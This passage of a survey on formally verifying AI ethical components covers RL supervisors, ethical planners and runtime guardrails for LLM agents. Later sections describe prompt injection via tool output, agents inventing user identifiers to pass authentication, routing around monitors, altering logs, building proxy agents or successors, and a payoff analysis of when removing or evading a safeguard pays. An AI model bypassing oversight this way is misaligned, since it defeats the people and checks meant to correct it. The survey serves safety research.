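A normative supervisor can handle such dilemmas. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, describes one built for the arcade game Pac-Man. The player normally avoids ghosts, but a "power pellet" makes them edible for a while, and each ghost eaten earns 200 points. The team added a "vegan" rule that forbids eating ghosts.

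Before each move, the supervisor receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, along with the list of possible actions. It translates them into defeasible deontic logic, a deontic logic whose rules can have exceptions. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if an edible ghost is in the cell to the north or in a cell next to that one. An automated theorem prover then works out which actions the rules forbid, the supervisor removes them, and the learned action policy picks the best of the rest. If the rules forbid every action, the supervisor scores each one by the number of rules it complies with minus the number it violates, and keeps the actions with the highest score. Unlike Ethan's ranking, this score gives every violation the same weight, however grave.

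The supervisor reasons while the game runs, so people can change the rules without retraining the learner. A longer study, *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022), reports that the theorem prover took an average of 1.1 milliseconds to reach its conclusions. The results below are for action policies that had learned to hunt edible ghosts. The first two rows come from the original study and the last two from the longer one.

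| Rules | Games | Won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 87% | 1,503.5 | 1.70 |
| Eat no ghosts | 100 | 92% | 1,211.7 | 0.00 |
| Eat no ghosts | 1,000 | 90.7% | 1,209.9 | 0.043 |
| Eat no ghosts, avoid power pellets | 1,000 | 13.9% | 28.4 | 0.00 |

In the longer test, Pac-Man ate 43 ghosts even though the supervisor was working as designed. The supervisor looks only one move ahead, so it can let Pac-Man enter a position where every move is forbidden. The team proved that under the vegan rule this happens only when Pac-Man is caught between two edible ghosts or when an edible ghost blocks the way out of a dead end. A shield would have ruled out these positions in advance where possible.

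How often Pac-Man gets trapped therefore depends on what it has learned. Two tests used the same supervisor and the same rule, which protected only the blue ghost. With a action policy that had little training, Pac-Man ate one blue ghost in 100 games. With a better-trained policy, it ate none in 1,000, probably because it had no reason to enter the dangerous dead end.

Learning can also lead to more violations. In one variant, the first violation lifted the ban on eating ghosts for the rest of the game, and in another it lifted the ban only for ghosts of the same colour. Pac-Man broke the rule 55 times in 1,000 games in the first variant and 57 times in the second. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the extra points available after a violation, which led the learner into more positions where it could not avoid eating a ghost. The mechanism is the same as with the delivery robot, but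 the evidence is weak. Counts of this size vary by about seven through chance, and Pac-Man had broken the ordinary ban up to 43 times. The team suggests withholding rewards for anything that results from a violation.

The last row of the table shows a different weakness, which comes from the action policy. Pac-Man can win without eating power pellets, but its policy had learned to play without this restriction. The policy still ranked the forbidden move first, and its next-best move was sometimes to stand still until a ghost arrived. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) therefore uses the supervisor during training, to punish forbidden actions instead of removing them. Two learning methods produced the same policy, and the size of the punishment made no difference. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld,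 Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) also trains agents to minimise penalties for violations, including violations of rules with exceptions and of duties that arise only after another violation. An agent trained this way can pursue its goal and follow the rules together, but nothing blocks a forbidden action unless the filter also stays in place after training.

### Checking the learned action policy itself

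Instead of filtering a learner's actions, verifiers can wait until it has learned an action policy and then check the result. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, do this for requirements that involve probability. In their main example, a drone carries hazardous biological material to a hospital in high wind. Each move has a 30% chance of pushing it in a direction it did not choose, so no action policy can guarantee that it will never cross a playground. The requirement is therefore

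P≥0.75 [¬◇playground]

or, in words, the drone must have at least a 75% chance of never reaching the playground.

In their logic, an agent is obliged to meet a requirement if every action policy that maximises its expected reward meets it. Their program finds one such policy, deletes the actions that policy would not take, and passes the rest to Storm, a probabilistic model checker. A failed check means that the reward and the requirement conflict. A second program then changes the policy in small steps. Each step raises the chance of avoiding the playground if that chance is below 75%, and otherwise raises the expected reward. A simpler version pursues both aims at once.

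| Action policy | Expected reward | Chance of avoiding the playground |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward only | 142 | close to 0 |
| Pursues both aims at once | just under 110 | close to 100% |
| Alternates between the aims | almost 120 | about 75% |

The alternating method gains about 10 points of reward by accepting that the drone will cross the playground on about one flight in four. Some people would find this unacceptable, but they can see the threshold in the formula and object to it. In Ethan, a comparable threshold is hidden in the planner that writes the annotations. Because the alternating method hovers around 75%, engineers also need to check the version they finally choose.

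Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also checked a model of a cart that balances a pole. The model has 50,000 states and more than 3 million transitions, and they report that checking each obligation took 21 to 25 seconds on an ordinary processor. A separate program had built the model from recordings of the cart moving at random, so the result applies to the real cart only as far as those recordings represent its behaviour. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, have since developed another way to improve an action policy under such a requirement. They prove that it reaches a local maximum, which is the best result among similar policies but may not be the best overall.

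One experiment shows why engineers should not remove a shield just because training went well. In 24 randomly generated grid worlds, agents needed a better than 75% chance of never touching a coin, although coins were worth points. Agents that trained behind a shield and followed only the reward never took a forbidden action. But without the shield, their average chance of complying would have fallen below 20%, because they had never needed to learn to avoid coins. The alternating method was meant to make the shield unnecessary after training, but the average chance that its agents would comply levelled off below 75%.

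### Learning the ethical rules

When a system learns its ethical rules, the form in which it stores them matters most for verification. Dennis and Fisher note that existing techniques still apply if the system learns an explicit representation, such as a set of written rules. A verifier can recheck each new version, just as it can after a user edits Juno's rules.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) presents a prototype that learns such rules. A simulated robot delivers packages across a narrow bridge. It may meet people on the bridge, whom it could push into the water, and people in the water, who drown unless it rescues them. The robot uses default rules, each of which derives an obligation from a fact unless a higher-priority rule blocks it. After a mistake, a "moral judge" names the reason the robot overlooked, and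 the robot adds a rule or changes the priorities.

Suppose the robot knows only that it must not push people off the bridge. It then learns from the judge that it must rescue people in the water and that rescue has priority. Its rules change as follows:

| Person in the water | Person on the bridge | Before the feedback | After the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Deliver | Deliver |
| No | Yes | Do not push | Do not push |
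| Yes | No | Deliver | Rescue |
| Yes | Yes | Do not push | Rescue, even if this means pushing |

A model checker could search these four situations at once. If the verifier had written the property that the robot must never push anyone off the bridge, the new rules would fail, and the last row would be the counterexample. Dargasz thinks pushing one person to save another is arguably justifiable, so the property might need to change instead of the rules. Either way, people would see the consequence of their feedback before the robot acted on it. This matters because a correction in one case applies to every case with the same morally relevant facts. If the rules depend only on whether someone is in the water, the robot will treat a strong swimmer and a drowning child the same way.

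The prototype shows that a learner can acquire explicit rules and act on them in a small simulated world. The judge was a rule-based program, so the experiments do not show how well the method would work with human judges who contradict one another. Proofs about the rules would not cover how the robot carries them out. Dargasz proposes enforcing the ban on pushing with a shield, which could have its own guarantee. But the robot learns to perform rescues through reinforcement learning with a neural network, and engineers would have to measure how often it succeeds.

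### Values stored only in network weights

A system that learns its values purely as network weights has no written rules to check, and Dennis and Fisher think such systems may be beyond formal verification for now.

Formal tools for neural networks do exist, but they prove properties of a different kind. A typical one concerns a single input x, such as an image, and all the inputs x′ that differ from it by at most a small amount ε in each number:

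‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε → label(x′) = label(x)

If this property, called local robustness, holds, no change of that size alters the network's answer. A tool either proves the property or returns an input that violates it. The computation required can grow very quickly with the size of the network. Many networks consist of units that are either on or off for a given input, so 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Tools avoid checking most of these patterns by calculating limits on each unit's output.

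*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that, on a series of problems from the Cora benchmark, several neural network verification tools found violations in roughly 6 to 18 seconds, while others returned no result. These times do not establish the largest network the tools can handle, because difficulty also depends on the network's design and on how wide a range of inputs the property covers.

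Local robustness is also much weaker than faithful annotation. A network that mistakes a person for a shadow in one image and every similar image is still locally robust. To prove that a network always recognises people, verifiers would first need a mathematical definition of which images contain a person, which nobody has. Properties such as respect for dignity are even harder to define.

Verifiers could prove more about a small network whose inputs already have a meaning. Suppose a network receives scores for injury, damage and delay and returns a preference for each option. A useful property to prove would be that raising the injury score never makes an option more attractive when the other scores stay the same. This property covers only one aspect of the network's values, but it is precise, and people can judge whether they want it without knowing anything about neural networks.

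### Proposals for verifying during learning

If a system keeps learning after deployment, a single proof beforehand is not enough. Delgrange proposes agents that learn and verify in a continuous loop. Each agent would learn a model of its environment in a form that a model checker can search, and estimate how reliable each part is. The verifier would reject risky changes to the action policy and send the agent to collect more data where the model is uncertain. In the warehouse, the verifier would mark the rarely visited shortcut as uncertified, even though the model predicts it is safe.

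This is still a research agenda, but some of its parts exist. Researchers have learned environment models whose error can be measured, and have developed methods that accept a new action policy only if it improves on the old one under every model consistent with the data. According to Delgrange, those methods need a lot of data and do not scale to general settings. A version for deep reinforcement learning has theoretical guarantees but no practical algorithm that uses the learned model to choose actions.

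In the most ambitious part of the proposal, a large language model would write new environment models and revise the specification when circumstances change, such as when a corridor is blocked. A verifier would check the results and return any counterexamples. This may be reasonable for a delivery route, but if the language model also revised an ethical requirement, it could remove a conflict by weakening the requirement, and the proof would succeed. People would have to approve each change to the requirements before the agent used it.

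## When the system plans without a fixed list of options

The planners in Ethan's test scenarios were hard-coded. Dennis and colleagues named several existing planning programs that could replace them, but building one was outside their project. A real planner composes plans from smaller steps. With 20 possible steps, it can make 3.2 million five-step plans, and nobody will have read those plans or checked their labels before the ethical component compares them.

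A proof that the component always selects the plan with the best label also covers plans the system invents. But a good label is weaker evidence that an invented plan is good, because the people who wrote the ethical policy may never have imagined it.

### Harms missing from the policy

If the policy does not name a plan's only harm, the plan's list of violations is empty. The component then ranks the plan equal to a harmless one and above every plan with a named harm. An unnamed harm can also improve the rank of a plan that has other violations. Ethan's general policy forbids harm to animals, but the concerns published for the low-fuel emergency do not mention animals. Suppose the planner also proposes landing in a field of sheep. Unless it counts sheep as objects on the ground, it lists only a violation of the low-flying rule. The row of violations is then 00010, which ranks above 01010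 for the empty road, so the aircraft lands in the field.

A wider search finds more of these plans. Suppose that 1 plan in 10,000 has an unnamed harm and no named one, and that the planner draws plans independently. The formula used earlier for a neural network's misses then gives the chance of finding at least one such plan:

| Plans searched | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2% |
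| 200 | 2% |
| 2,000 | 18% |
| 20,000 | 86% |

Plans from one search often share steps, so in practice these harms cluster. This makes the chance lower, but it still rises as the search gets larger.

In an emergency where every other plan violates a named concern, the component always selects the plan whose only harm is unnamed. If instead 1 plan in 1,000 is harmless, a search of 20,000 finds about 20 harmless plans and two whose only harm is unnamed. A random choice among these picks a harmful plan about 9% of the time. The component picks one more often if it breaks ties by speed and ignoring the unnamed harm saves time.

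Engineers cannot solve this by keeping the search small. In the same example, a search of 20 plans finds a harmless one only about 2% of the time, so the component would usually have to choose a plan that violates a named concern. A wider search improves option coverage but depends more on vocabulary coverage.

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), give the example of a self-driving car whose ethical rules cover pedestrians but not wildlife. They recommend stating this limit in the owner's manual. That helps an owner who lives near a forest, but only if the developers have noticed the omission.

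### Plans whose steps all pass

Even when the policy names every harm, a component that checks one step at a time can approve a bad plan. Suppose it must choose between actions A and B, and scores harm as a cost:

| First action | Cost now | Lowest possible cost next | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The component selects A because A has no immediate penalty, but every action available one step later has a penalty of at least 10. Svegliato and colleagues call ethical governors "myopic" for this reason. The consequence engine in the grid and the Pac-Man supervisor both failed this way.

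Small harms can also add up. For example, a hospital robot may have a rule that lets it wait up to two minutes whenever someone blocks its way. If people block it ten times, the blood it carries can arrive 20 minutes late even though every wait is within the rule. The component therefore has to check the total delay. If it checks each step separately, looking further ahead does not help, because all the later waits pass too.

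Checking every plan is difficult because there are so many. With b possible actions at each step, there are bᵈ plans of d steps. For b = 10, there are 100,000 plans of five steps, 10 billion of ten steps and a million billion of 15 steps. A computer that checked a million plans per second would need nearly three hours for the ten-step plans and more than 30 years for the 15-step plans.

A planner can avoid most of this work when different plans lead to the same state, because it needs to find the best continuation from that state only once. With 1,000 states, ten actions and only one possible result per action, planning 15 steps takes at most 150,000 evaluations. However, the state space explosion limits how much this helps, because 30 yes-or-no facts give more than a billion states. Running totals add more states. To limit the robot's total delay, for example, the planner has to treat "in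 the corridor, four minutes late" and "in the corridor, ten minutes late" as different states.

### Judging whole plans in temporal logic

In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) write each value as a temporal-logic formula about everything that happens during a plan, and sort the values into ranked levels. To compare two plans, the planner finds the highest level at which they satisfy different values. At that level, the better plan satisfies every value that the other satisfies and at least one more, but if each plan satisfies a value that the other violates, neither is better. A second version of the ordering counts the values satisfied at each level, much as Ethan counts violations.

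Their example is a robot that delivers blood in a hospital. When a person blocks its way, it can wait after asking the person to move, or it can sound an air horn. Asking causes a delay. The horn annoys people and is also dangerous near the operating theatre.

| Formula | Meaning | Ask, then move | Sound the horn, then move |
|---|---|---|---|
| □¬dangerous | Never do anything dangerous | Satisfied | Satisfied, except near the theatre |
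| □¬annoyed | Never annoy anyone | Satisfied | Violated |
| ◇destination | Reach the destination | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| ◇(destination ∧ ¬delayed) | Reach it without delay | Violated | Satisfied |

The last two formulas are the robot's goals, and a setting called the "degree of morality" determines their rank. On a routine delivery the goals come last, so the robot asks. For an urgent delivery to an operation, they rank above not annoying anyone, and the robot sounds the horn. Near the theatre it asks even when the delivery is urgent, because avoiding danger still ranks first. The setting could also place the goals above avoiding danger, so Grandi and colleagues advise restricting it. An engineer should also make sure that the planner cannot change the setting, or the planner could treat every delivery as urgent.

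Formulas about whole plans can also require one action to follow another. In one of the paper's examples, the robot must close an external door immediately after opening it in cold weather. A component that checks only the opening action cannot determine whether the robot will close the door.

Grandi and colleagues proved that a computer can compare two finished plans quickly, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. They also proved that deciding whether any better plan of limited length exists is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. All known methods for such problems can take exponential time. Ordinary planning is equally hard, so adding the ethical ranking does not make the problem fundamentally harder. But it is much easier to show that a plan is the best of those offered than to show that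 the planner missed nothing better, and Grandi and colleagues accept that a practical system often cannot guarantee that it has found the best plan.

The method had not yet been implemented on a robot. It assumes a single robot in a known environment, where each action has one certain result. It works less well for values that a plan can satisfy to different degrees. A harm affects the comparison of plans only if someone has written a formula for it.

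### Constraining a decision model

Svegliato and colleagues deal with uncertain results by using a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states and actions, the probability of each result and the reward for it. An ordinary planner looks for the action policy π with the highest expected reward, V(π). Svegliato and colleagues add a condition:

maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π)

Here ρ is a moral principle that an action policy as a whole either satisfies or violates. Because ρ is a condition separate from the reward, no reward can justify violating it. If engineers instead subtracted points for harm, a large enough reward could outweigh the harm.

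The team tested three principles on a simulated self-driving car, each a simplified version of an ethical theory:

- Under divine command theory, the car never takes an action that has any chance of leading to a forbidden state, such as driving above the speed limit.
- Under prima facie duties, the expected total penalty for neglecting duties stays within a tolerance.
- Under virtue ethics, the car does only what a moral exemplar did in the same state.

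The second principle addresses harms that add up. It takes the form

Σ μ(s, a) × penalty(s, a) ≤ τ

where μ(s, a) is the expected number of times that the car takes action a in state s, with later times counting for less, and τ is the tolerance. The sum covers the whole trip, so many small penalties can exceed the limit together. It is also an average over possible trips, so a single trip may exceed the limit. All three principles are linear in μ, which means that standard linear programming can find the best action policy that satisfies them.

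Reward in this model depends on driving time. The "price of morality" is how much worse the car does than one that simply drives as fast as it can:

| Principle | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never speed | 15% | 15% | 20% |
| Never speed, and slow down in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21% | 22% | 28% |
| Duties with a strict tolerance | 16% | 17% | 24% |
| Duties with a loose tolerance | 8% | 7% | 19% |
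| Follow cautious exemplars who also avoid highways and busy campuses | 41% | 94% | 30% |

In a user study, seven experts in planning and robotics implemented the same ethical requirements for a car in two ways. The car could drive too fast for the pedestrian traffic at most once per trip on average, and it could never speed in heavy traffic. When the experts wrote these requirements as duties with a tolerance, every resulting policy met them and was as fast as possible. When they changed the rewards instead, most of the policies were either too aggressive or slower than necessary. Writing the duties took 24 minutes on average, compared with 45 for changing the rewards.

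Seven people are a small sample, and a tolerance can directly express a limit of one violation on average. The study therefore supports keeping ethics separate from reward when the requirements fit the available principles, but it does not show how developers would manage with requirements that are harder to express.

Sometimes no action policy satisfies the principle. In that case, Svegliato and colleagues advise developers to reconsider the system's moral implications and possibly change the model or the principle. That is reasonable during design, but an aircraft in an emergency needs a ranking like Ethan's.

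### Rules for language-model agents

Both methods need a complete model of what each action can do. Nobody has such a model for an agent that plans with a large language model and acts by calling tools, such as a payment service or an airline's booking system. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* argues that verification before deployment is not enough for agents that form new goals and plans, and proposes that they also check themselves while running. Each check specifies the events that trigger it, a property that must hold over a certain period, and optionally a countermeasure to take if the property fails.

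Researchers have since applied similar ideas to language-model agents. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing rules about an agent's actions. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses one agent to check another against policy documents. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) and *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) use program verifiers, which prove properties of code without running it.

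| System | Who writes the rules | What a verifier proves beforehand | What happens at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, by Wang and colleagues | People or a language model | Nothing | The program checks each action against the rules |
| ShieldAgent, by Chen and colleagues | A language model, with optional expert review | Nothing | A guard agent weighs the relevant rules |
| VeriGuard, by Miculicich and colleagues | A language model, which can ask the user questions | The checking code meets its formal constraints | A language model supplies the inputs to the checking code |
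| Soteria, by He and colleagues | A language model, with human validation | Every run of a fully verified plan obeys the rules | A monitor checks each tool call |

An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, if the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member, the program asks the user to confirm. Wang and colleagues tested the language on simulated household robots with ten categories of hazard. Without rules, the robots carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category. The rules blocked every dangerous instruction, but the robots' success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The team wrote its rules for these hazards, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds.

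One of the rules partly guards against unnamed harms by letting the robot pour liquid only onto objects on an approved list, such as houseplants. The rule stops it from pouring water onto a laptop even if nobody thought of laptops. Ethan, by contrast, treats unlisted outcomes as harmless. The drawback of the approved list is that the robot also refuses to water a plant that nobody has listed.

Rules written by OpenAI's o1 language model did less well. They caught 87.26% of risky code and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios. Some rules recognised only the sensitive files in the examples and missed similar ones, and another banned pouring altogether. For the household robots, Wang and colleagues describe the 95.56% figure in one place as the share of risky cases stopped and in another as the precision. They also report a recall of 70.96%, which would mean the rules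 missed nearly three in ten risky cases.

ShieldAgent uses a language model to turn documents, such as company policies or the EU's AI Act, into temporal-logic rules. Because some of these rules may be wrong, the system learns a weight for each and allows an action a only if

P(a) − P(not a) ≥ ε

where P is a probability based on the weights of the rules satisfied in each case, and ε is a threshold that the user can adjust. A heavy rule in favour of an action can therefore outweigh a lighter rule against it. In the team's tests, ShieldAgent found 90.1% of the violated rules and had a false positive rate of 4.8%. The rules are formal, but the guarantee is statistical.

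### What the verifiers add

VeriGuard's proof covers the code that allows or blocks an action. A language model writes this code and a set of formal constraints, and the verifier proves that the code meets them. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the result is sound only if the user confirms that the constraints express what the user meant. At run time, another language model reads the agent's text and extracts the code's inputs, such as the recipients of an email. This step raises the problem of faithful annotation again, because if the model misses a recipient, the verified code bases its decision on an incomplete list.

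The team tested agents against attacks such as malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Without a defence, 50% to 64% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With VeriGuard, none did. But none succeeded either when the team simply asked a language model whether each action complied with the policy. The main difference was in how many of their own tasks the agents completed:

| Agent's model | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, language model as judge | Attack, VeriGuard |
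|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.7% | 42.1% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.5% | 56.7% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.1% | 43.1% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.8% | 89.0% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

When the team added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added formal verification. The experiment therefore does not show that verification stopped any attacks. Verification could still matter for inputs outside the test set.

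The response to a violation had a large effect on task completion. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ending the task stopped every attack but left no tasks completed. Stopping only the offending tool call raised completion to 44.6%. Telling the agent which rule it had broken and asking for a new plan raised it to 62.1%, but 11.9% of attacks then succeeded because the agent could still act unsafely. Combining the last two responses gave 63.3% completion and no successful attacks.

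Soteria comes closest to judging whole plans. Before the agent calls any tool, a language model writes a plan as a diagram of states, tool calls and conditions. The verifier then checks that:

- every call meets the tool's stated requirements;
- the plan cannot get stuck;
- every path through the plan obeys the rules.

One airline rule allows each cancellation only after a call has confirmed that the passenger has not flown any part of the same reservation. In the paper's example, a plan looks up the booking, confirms that it is less than 24 hours old and cancels it. The verifier rejects this plan because it does not check for flown flights, and the language model has to repair it.

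The language model sometimes fails to produce a fully verified plan within the allowed attempts, and the agent might not follow the plan. A monitor therefore also checks every call and blocks any that would break a rule. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can consult the plan for another way to finish the task.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models. All its runs obeyed the formal rules, compared with at most 93% for other methods. The monitor's design largely ensures this, so the task completion results are more informative. By planning ahead, Soteria raised task completion by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points over the best alternative, depending on the model and the benchmark.

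The people who validated Soteria's rules went through each policy clause by clause. They looked for rules that a program can check from the record of tool calls and that apply to actions that change something, such as a database. A rule about refunds meets both conditions, but a rule against pressuring a worried customer probably does not.

### Beyond the next tool call

Most other safeguards judge one call at a time. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that runtime monitors provide "only one-step or short-horizon guarantees". It also describes agents that invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks, or found another unsafe route after a monitor blocked the direct one. Blocking one action therefore does not show that the rest of the plan is safe.

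A list of forbidden calls can't express rules about longer sequences of actions. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) points out that some rule languages can require an earlier step but not a later one, so they can require identification before a refund but not a receipt afterwards. The paper's method uses contracts that separate what the agent must do from what its surroundings must do, which makes it easier to see which assumption failed.

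Rules about the past also depend on accurate records. *Soteria* requires that the amount of a refund come from an earlier look-up of the reservation, so the monitor has to know where the number came from. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which applies temporal-logic monitors to recorded attacks, treats trustworthy records as a prerequisite. If an agent can write or alter its own records, it can satisfy a rule about the past without doing what the rule requires.

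All these systems also assume mediation, which means that every action passes through them, because they cannot block actions that bypass them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 on incidents in which agents under test reached outside systems, which is evidence that mediation can fail. Engineers therefore have to restrict an agent's network access and permissions using mechanisms the agent does not control, and test those restrictions separately from the rules.

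## When the system can change or remove the component

A system that can edit its own code or start other programs may be able to change or remove its ethical component. Several researchers who study very capable AI have concluded that a separate ethical module would be a poor safeguard for such a system.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine a machine that is far better than people at achieving its goals, whatever those goals are, and whose designers add rules "outside of" the goals. The machine would treat the rules as obstacles, and people would have to out-think it to keep them in force. It could exploit loopholes, delete the section of its source code that contains the rules, or build new machines without them.

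Once a system has edited, bypassed or replaced a module, a proof about that module no longer describes what the system does. A capable optimiser, meaning a system that searches widely for actions that achieve its goals, has a reason to remove any module that blocks a highly rated plan.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of self-improving AI, sets a much higher standard in *What I Think, If Not Why*. He wants a guarantee that holds through a billion consecutive self-modifications and covers the criterion the AI uses to search for actions, rather than the external consequences. Fisher and his colleagues also verify what an agent tries to do instead of what then happens, but Yudkowsky wants the proof to cover more of the system. It would cover whatever drives the whole search for actions, including the search for changes to the system's own code.

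Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, similarly argue that a certificate for a learning system's current behaviour does not cover the learner that will produce its later behaviour. For example, a system might keep giving acceptable answers while it edits its learning rule so that human corrections have less and less effect, and no test of its current answers would reveal the change.

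### What the system can write to

How far the objection applies depends on what the system can change.

| The system can write to | Condition that can fail as a result |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the component or its inputs | None |
| Its surroundings, but not the component | Mediation, faithful annotation, option coverage |
| The component | Integrity |
| A successor | Faithful annotation when the component approves the successor, then mediation |

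Ethan belongs in the first row. It adds a planner's suggestions to its plan library, but AJPF explored those changes as ordinary program states. No plan in the published scenarios alters the ethical policy or the code that compares plans. Self-modification adds no new way for the other conditions to fail, though they can still fail for the reasons given earlier, such as a poor sensor or an omitted harm.

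An agent that can write files, send network requests and start programs belongs in the second row, even if the component's own files are locked. It may find a way to affect the outside world without going through the component, which breaks mediation. It may also alter a log or database that the annotations depend on, so that a harmful plan is labelled harmless. If it can change the planner, it can keep acceptable options from reaching the component. In each case the component still selects the option with the best label, as the proof established.

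*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a conference talk transcript, gives two more examples. A system that cannot change its own code could build "proxy agents" that perform the forbidden computation elsewhere. It could also add a layer of software that interprets instructions, then change the instructions in that layer while leaving its original code the same.

If the system can edit the component, a very small change can make a proof about it no longer apply. In the brake-failure scenario, deleting the one line of Ethan's policy that concerns people makes the aircraft turn right, towards the airport worker, as it does when a neural network fails to detect the worker. The component still compares the options as before, but it uses a policy that nobody verified.

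A system can also change what the component does without editing its file, because a program's behaviour depends on the runtime, the software that executes it. Omohundro (2008) suggests that a system without permission to edit its own code could alter the runtime, or trick a human operator into making the change. Engineers should therefore treat write access to the runtime as write access to the component.

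The last row covers a system that builds another system to replace it or act for it. The original component may remain intact and may even have approved the project. Writing a program harms nobody at the time, so a component that checks only immediate outcomes does not veto it. Unless the annotation includes what the successor will do later, the component approves a successor whose actions it never checks.

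### When removal pays

Suppose an agent rates a vetoed plan at 10 and the best permitted plan at 6, and removing the component subtracts 1. Removing the component and carrying out the vetoed plan gives 10 − 1 = 9, which scores higher than the permitted plan. If the agent's own goals also count the violation as −20, removal gives 10 − 20 − 1 = −11, and the agent does better with the permitted plan.

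In general, let v be the value of the vetoed plan apart from the violation, p the value of the best permitted plan, c the cost of removal and h the weight of the violation in the agent's own goals. Removal pays if

v − c − h > p

With the numbers above, any h greater than 3 is enough to make removal unprofitable. But the required weight depends on what the agent stands to gain:

| Situation | Remove and act | Keep the component | Removal pays |
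|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 − 1 = 9 | 6 | Yes |
| Violation counts as −20 | 10 − 20 − 1 = −11 | 6 | No |
| Violation counts as −20, vetoed plan worth 100 | 100 − 20 − 1 = 79 | 6 | Yes |
| Removal costs 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 6 | No |
| Removal costs 5, same choice arises twice | 20 − 5 = 15 | 12 | Yes |

A fixed penalty fails if a plan is valuable enough to outweigh it. Designers could instead rank avoiding harm above every other goal, as Ethan does, so that no gain compensates for a violation. They would then face the earlier problem of how to treat very small risks.

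The last two rows show a weakness of relying on barriers. The agent takes a loss once, when it removes the component, but gains 4 each time the choice comes up. Over n choices, the loss must be at least 4n to offset the gain. A barrier that imposes a loss of 100 is enough for 25 choices, but an agent that expects 1,000 choices would gain 4,000.

Barriers also work by making attempts to change or remove the component fail. Suppose the agent values a successful attempt at 10 and the permitted plan at 6, and an attempt lowers its payoff by 1 and succeeds with probability q. If the agent can still carry out the permitted plan after a failed attempt, it does better by trying when 10q + 6(1 − q) − 1 > 6, or when q is above 25%. If people shut the agent down after a failed attempt, and it rates that outcome at 0, it does better by trying only when 10q − 1 > 6, or when q is above 70%. Detecting and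 responding to attempts can therefore deter an agent even when the barrier is imperfect. Omohundro is pessimistic about this approach with very capable systems because he expects external constraints to lead to an arms race of measures and countermeasures.

An agent can behave as if it had done this arithmetic without actually doing it. Through trial and error, the delivery robot described earlier found the one shortcut that its predictor misjudged. If the robot had been able to switch off the predictor, it could have learned to do that in the same way.

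None of these numbers come from measurements. The incentive disappears if the agent has no separate goal that the component blocks. Ethan has goals, but it selects plans by their ethical ranking, so it doesn't score a forbidden plan at 10 and look for ways to carry it out. The arithmetic applies more directly to a governor that filters the output of a planner or learner that has its own reward.

### Agents that protect their goals

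*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions, the functions that score how desirable each outcome is, even if they could change their own code. A system that now rates outcomes by one function will generally achieve less by that function if it later pursues another.

In the talk, he gives three exceptions:

- A utility function may refer to itself, for example by giving a high score if the stored function has the value zero.
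- The function may take up so much storage that deleting rarely used parts is worthwhile.
- An agent in a conflict may add a desire for retribution and reveal it to an opponent, so that its threats become believable.

He regards the first two as unlikely in practice and the third as more interesting.

The Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, illustrates the argument with Gandhi. If someone offered him a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it because he does not want people to die. On this view, designers have to build an AI whose own preferences are good, rather than add a conscience module to stop it from acting on its preferences. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise reject proposals to limit harm by constraining an AI's behaviour, and want engineers to design systems around human values.

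Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the goal-protection argument holds. In their model, each action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and the policy or utility function it will use from the next step on. An agent rates an action by its expected value Q, which adds the score of the next step to the value V of everything after it. A factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later scores count for less. With E for the expected value, u for the utility function and π for the policy, the three types of agent are:

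| Agent | How it rates an action | Utility function for judging the future | Policy it assumes it will follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[u_next + γV(π_now)] | Whichever one it will have then | The current one |
| Ignorant | E[u_now + γV_now(π_now)] | The current one | The current one |
| Realistic | E[u_now + γV_now(π_next)] | The current one | The one its action installs |

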